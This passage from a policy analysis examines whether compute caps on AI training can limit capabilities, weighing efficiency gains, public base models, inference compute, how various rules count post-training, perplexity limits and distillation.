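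More recent results suggest that even a strict cap leaves a lot of room to train capable base models. The startup Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, around half the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3, and cost about half a million dollars. A run ten times larger outperformed every publicly available base model at predicting text, and would have exceeded the cap only slightly. Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the compute saving was 47-fold on private code and 15-fold on mathematical reasoning.

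Magic compared how well these models predict text, but models with equal loss may not perform equally well after post-training. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of rare correct answers can get worse while loss keeps improving. Still, a fiftyfold saving in compute would bring most of the downloadable models that exceeded the cap in 2025 under it.

A cap might slow this drift, because some methods only become worthwhile in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A model design that uses only some of its parameters for each token might save 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but match a fourfold increase in compute at 10²⁵. Developers who can't train above 10²⁴ would gain less from such methods and find them harder to discover. Gains from better data are less likely to depend on scale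 this way, since Patel and Han found large ones at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

OpenAI's chart looks like further evidence of drift but is hard to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster. But the chart's horizontal axis is release date, so the later models may simply have used much more compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot against training FLOP, which would show whether a capped developer could have made similar progress.

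In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a plausible explanation in which compute plays a large part. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it succeeded, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and draw on computing capacity it had been unable to use. If so, a compute cap would have prevented some of the acceleration, because part of it came from larger training runs.

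### Base models that are already public

Stronger base models are already available. Scher and colleagues report that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. They list R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the latter at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that forbids new training runs still can't recall every copy that people around the world have downloaded.

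Distillation costs the owner of such a copy very little. Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities. Buying the chips would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, but renting them for that run would have cost less than $50. At full speed, the cluster could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²³ in ten weeks, although real training runs usually take at least twice as long. It could therefore do every distillation run in this field's best-known small-dataset studies outside the view of inspectors.

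These old models should matter less if efficiency keeps improving. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 8 months, developers could train a base model as good as gpt-oss-120B under the 10²⁴ cap after about 19 months. Existing public models would then no longer offer a way around the cap, because new models trained under it would be as good. Until then, the best downloadable base model sets the effective ceiling, whatever the legal limit on new training.

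Existing base models may already be capable enough to enable much of what caps are meant to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training today's base models could produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. Such a system could probably then build more capable AIs despite a limit on perplexity. This concern is about the leading companies' own base models, which are stronger than any public one, so it applies most to a cap that leaves those models in use.

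### Paying at use time instead

A limit on training computation doesn't cover the computation used to run a model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME24 with a vote over 64 attempts, almost 11 points more than the 32-billion-parameter student scored with one attempt. If the solutions are similar in length, the vote takes about 15 times as much computation as the larger model's single attempt. A developer limited to the smaller model could match the larger one's accuracy on these problems by using more computation for each answer.

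Sampling many attempts helps only on problems the model can already solve some of the time, and only if there is a way to pick out the good attempts. Voting works for exams with short answers, and an agent can run tests on software, but a research plan has no such check. Longer reasoning also has limits, since the gains from budget forcing levelled off after a few insertions of "Wait". Using much more computation per query is expensive with millions of users, though a developer who wanted an AI system mainly for its own research might accept the cost.

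Computation spent running a model can also contribute to training. A developer can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, then fine-tune on the attempts that pass a check. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts often takes more computation than updating the parameters. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. A developer generating attempts for training would be running an existing model, so inspectors would also need to know how the output was used.

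### How rules count post-training

Lawmakers and researchers have treated post-training in quite different ways.

| Rule or proposal | What happens at the threshold | How post-training counts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | monitoring above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴ | a separate ban on post-training existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | legal duties, with no ban | the modifier takes on duties after using more than a third of the original training compute |
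| California's SB 53 | legal duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, with no ban | later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to the original total |

MIRI's separate limit covers existing models, which would otherwise be exempt. It would probably restrict large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that R1's post-training took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, enough for at most about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chips often run well below full speed in reinforcement learning, so the actual total may be between 1 and 2 × 10²³, near or above the limit.

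Distillation would stay far below the cap. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took perhaps 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, under the same assumptions about trace length as before. Singhal and colleagues used 100 billion tokens to turn a 30-billion-parameter model into a software agent, and even that took at most 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. A run of that size would require approval and monitoring but would not be illegal.

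Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter model, that cutoff is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 47,000 times what s1 used. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute, the cutoff is a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. Almost no distillation would reach either cutoff.

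The European Union's AI Act counts computation more broadly for a developer's own models. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law) counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data together. Including the teacher's computation makes sense because the teacher produces the traces, but it adds little to the total. Writing 800,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each would take R1 about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus whatever it used on solutions that DeepSeek discarded.

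Lowering any of these thresholds enough to catch s1 would also catch an enormous amount of harmless work. A 10-million-parameter model trained on a few hundred billion tokens would use as much compute. FLOP measure how much calculation a developer did, but a good trace is valuable because of the large calculation the teacher's developer did earlier. A rule aimed at distillation would have to control access to strong teachers or to their outputs. Some companies already do this by hiding their models' reasoning, but other teachers can still be downloaded.

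A limit on perplexity would track the ceiling directly, so developers couldn't exceed it through more efficient pretraining, as they could under a fixed compute cap. But it would ignore post-training. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he also publishes the loss curve of Anthropic, the company he co-founded. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better ways of training.

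Perplexity is also easier to manipulate than a count of operations. Larsen and colleagues note that a model which never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on normal text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might not recognise a subtler change to the training data or objective. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, preferably alongside a limit on better pretraining methods. Without the second limit, developers would accumulate unused improvements and could advance very quickly if someone relaxed or broke the perplexity limit. A compute cap has the same weakness, except that developers can use many of the improvements straight away. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research on training methods.

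### Does distillation defeat a cap?

Distillation is good at spreading abilities that some model already has. The traces used to train s1 fit in a file of little more than ten megabytes, which could be copied to any number of developers. If one company trained above the cap, whether illegally or under an exemption, everyone with access to its model could use it to generate traces. A single significant violator might therefore make the cap fail much more widely than the number of illegal training runs would suggest. Existing models create the same problem, since people have already published hundreds of thousands of R1's traces.

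But distillation depends on a teacher that is stronger than the student. Ge and colleagues found that on-policy distillation widened a student's coverage only when the teacher could solve many more problems than the student. If all developers obeyed the cap, they would eventually run out of such teachers and have to rely on reinforcement learning and better pretraining for further progress. A student can occasionally outperform its teacher on particular tasks, but none of the evidence suggests that repeated distillation among equally strong models would produce steady gains.

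DeepSeek's experiments give a rough idea of how much the stronger teacher contributes. Reinforcement learning without R1's traces brought Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME24, while the 7-billion-parameter student trained on those traces reached 55.5%. A 10²⁴ cap would have allowed both models but not the teacher. The student had a newer base, and reinforcement-learning methods have improved since, so the 33-point difference probably overstates what the teacher added. It still suggests that much of the permitted model's success in the worked example depended on a teacher the cap would have ruled out.

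The gap between small and large students may also be wider on long tasks, which matter more to regulators because a system has to handle them to do AI research. The limited evidence on software agents suggests that long tasks favour larger base models.

A compute cap would therefore do little to restrict access to the reasoning ability of 2025, because the base models, the teachers and their traces are all public. It has a better chance of delaying abilities that no model has yet, because there would be no teacher to copy. The main ways those abilities could still emerge under a cap are reinforcement learning on existing base models and more efficient pretraining. How long a cap could delay them depends largely on how much unused ability the strongest existing base models contain, which outside researchers can't test on the models that companies keep private.
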